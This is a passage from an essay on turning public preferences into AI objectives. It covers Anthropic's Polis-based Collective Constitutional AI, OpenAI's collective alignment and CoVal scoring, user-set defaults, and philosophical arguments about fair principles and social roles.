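A floor generally works by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This protects a bigot who hates fair treatment of his neighbours as much as it protects a frightened patient. It also rewards people who exaggerate their losses.

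The figures are only as accurate as the estimates of each person's weights. In the kidney data, the weights predicted 87.8 per cent of choices not used to estimate them, which is good given that people changed their answers to 6.9 per cent of repeated questions. In the Moral Machine data, they predicted only 60.1 per cent, and on a measure that penalises confident mistakes they did worse than always forecasting 50 per cent. Errors of that size can make people look more divided than they are, so the loss of 41.8 per cent may be too high.

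Wojtowicz and colleagues say that setting the weights and floors concentrates power in the people who set them. They add that standard training already distributes harm through its choice of annotators, but less visibly. They leave open who should make these choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) likewise lists the governance of AI objectives among 18 unsolved problems in the field.

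### Asking the public

A company can ask people directly what rules its model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project put this question to about 1,000 Americans on Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis groups voters who vote alike, then scores a statement roughly by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it. With two groups, a statement accepted by 60 per cent of each scores 0.36. A statement accepted by 95 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other has nearly the same average support but scores only 0.19. This rule favours agreement across groups, so divisive statements tend to drop out.

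*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers turned the public's preferences into a "constitution", a set of principles in ordinary language, and trained a model to follow it. About half of the ideas in this constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic kept control of its products, and later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3.

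OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT and its other models in a document called the Model Spec. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller exercise that August with about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States.

The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

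The 80 per cent agreement is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. It also warns that the Spec can support different rankings, and that the model applying it had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec's wording.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote proposals, which a model checked against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

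OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that a participant judging one conversation could not see, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. It says public input is less likely to change the principles at the top of its hierarchy.

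OpenAI had the final say on whether to allow erotica for adults. In August it did not adopt this change, noting that participants had judged such material without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence. In October it announced that it would allow erotica for adult users. When people objected, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. The participants' rankings were the same in both months, so the decision to reverse course was OpenAI's.

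### From reasons to a score

The same participants also gave reasons, which OpenAI published in January 2026. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), people rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Readers can see from these criteria why people liked an answer, which a reward model does not show.

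Hitzig and colleagues score an answer by adding up the contributions of the criteria it meets. Each criterion contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 contributes 10, so it counts for more. With a square root instead, the first criterion would contribute 16 and the second would still contribute 10. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not be the best one.

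Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each prompt, with up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. On balance, participants wanted the model both to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The short list contains neither criterion. Under its criteria, the model should warn about the law, challenge stereotypes, mention the business case for women leaders and refuse to encourage job advertisements for men only. Most people could probably accept that list, but it leaves open whether the model should condemn the manager. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among participants.

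They tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. The scores matched the group's combined rankings better than individual choices. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons. When they combined everyone's rankings of the answers to a prompt into one ranking, the scores matched about 75 per cent of its comparisons.

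### Letting people choose for themselves

If people want different things from a chatbot, a company could let each user decide instead of looking for one answer. Ana can ask for short replies and Ben for long ones, and neither has to outvote the other. OpenAI does this in part. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, such as tone and level of detail, which users and developers can change.

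*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading language models. The models' narrower range also affects the data that companies collect, because if a model offers four answers with the same outlook, annotators with a different outlook cannot show what they want. The researchers got better results by prompting models to write deliberately different answers before asking people to choose.

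Personal settings work when an answer affects only the person who asked. They don't work for allocating a kidney, because Ana's system and Ben's can't give the same organ to different patients. Many uses of a chatbot fall between these cases. If Ben asks for political messages tailored to his neighbours' fears, his settings affect people who never chose them. Someone therefore has to decide which choices to leave to the user, and that decision applies to everyone. A separate model for each country or religion raises the same difficulty. It also leaves people who disagree with their own group's majority in the same position as any other minority.

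### Fair principles and social roles

In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, rather than for the true morality or the largest sum of satisfied preferences. People's preferences may be uninformed, malicious or adapted to unjust conditions. He suggested looking for an overlapping consensus, as Rawls did, perhaps on human rights, or asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He also considered voting methods.

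Fair principles would settle part of the kidney case. Hardly anyone who didn't know their own position would let a system allocate kidneys by race or wealth, even if adding up people's preferences favored it. But they may not settle whether the kidney should go to the patient who has waited longer or the one who would gain more years. People who didn't know their own position could still disagree about that, as Harsanyi and Rawls did, and the hospital has to pick one patient.

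Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues went further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences often fail to capture what people value and that some values cannot be measured on a single scale. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good accountant, for example, keeps honest books and refuses to hide income, even if her client would prefer otherwise. She does not try to maximise her client's satisfaction, let alone everybody's.

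This describes many jobs well, and it explains why an assistant may refuse a user without calculating everyone's welfare. In the kidney example, the role requires the system to apply published criteria, treat similar patients alike and take no bribes. It does not determine how many points a year of waiting should earn. In the United States, committees that include doctors, patients and donors' families propose such criteria and invite public comment. If an AI system applied the resulting criteria, it would be following a role, but the committees would already have weighed one patient's claim against another's.

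Gabriel's and Zhi-Xuan's approaches therefore rule out some bad objectives and leave the remaining choice to a process that people may find fairer. A defender of summed preferences can fairly ask how the negotiators should decide when they fail to agree. They face Arrow's problem again if they vote, and if they bargain, the result depends on what each side can get without an agreement.

### Consensus or the company's choice

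OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026, with comments from outside specialists. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text.

OpenAI reports that "real consensus is often possible" when contributors write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This improves on the economists' lists of agreed ends, which left out the trade-offs. The public exercises also give some support to the idea of consensus. Americans on Polis independently arrived at about half of Anthropic's ideas, and people from many countries largely agreed with OpenAI's principles on honesty, fairness and objectivity.

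The consensus OpenAI describes is among people who work on the same product for the same company, so they share an employer's interests. One of the three goals in the Spec's preamble is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate, which is a sensible goal for a business but not necessarily one the public would give its chatbot. The public also agreed least on political and sexual content, where a rule was most needed.

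Written principles can also hide disagreement. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict. Two people may both support "be honest" and "be kind", then disagree about what a model should tell a dying patient who asks for reassurance. OpenAI accepts that there is often no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and that making a model more intelligent will not settle which trade-offs it should make.

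On this evidence, the rulebooks record their developers' decisions, which overlap with public opinion in some areas and depart from it in others. OpenAI's better argument for publishing rules is that people can tell from a written rule whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a policy, and can object to the policy. This argument holds even without a consensus on what the rules should be. People cannot check a reward model in the same way, because it contains no written rules. But users who object to a rule cannot vote out the people who approved it, and a company that invites comments may ignore them.
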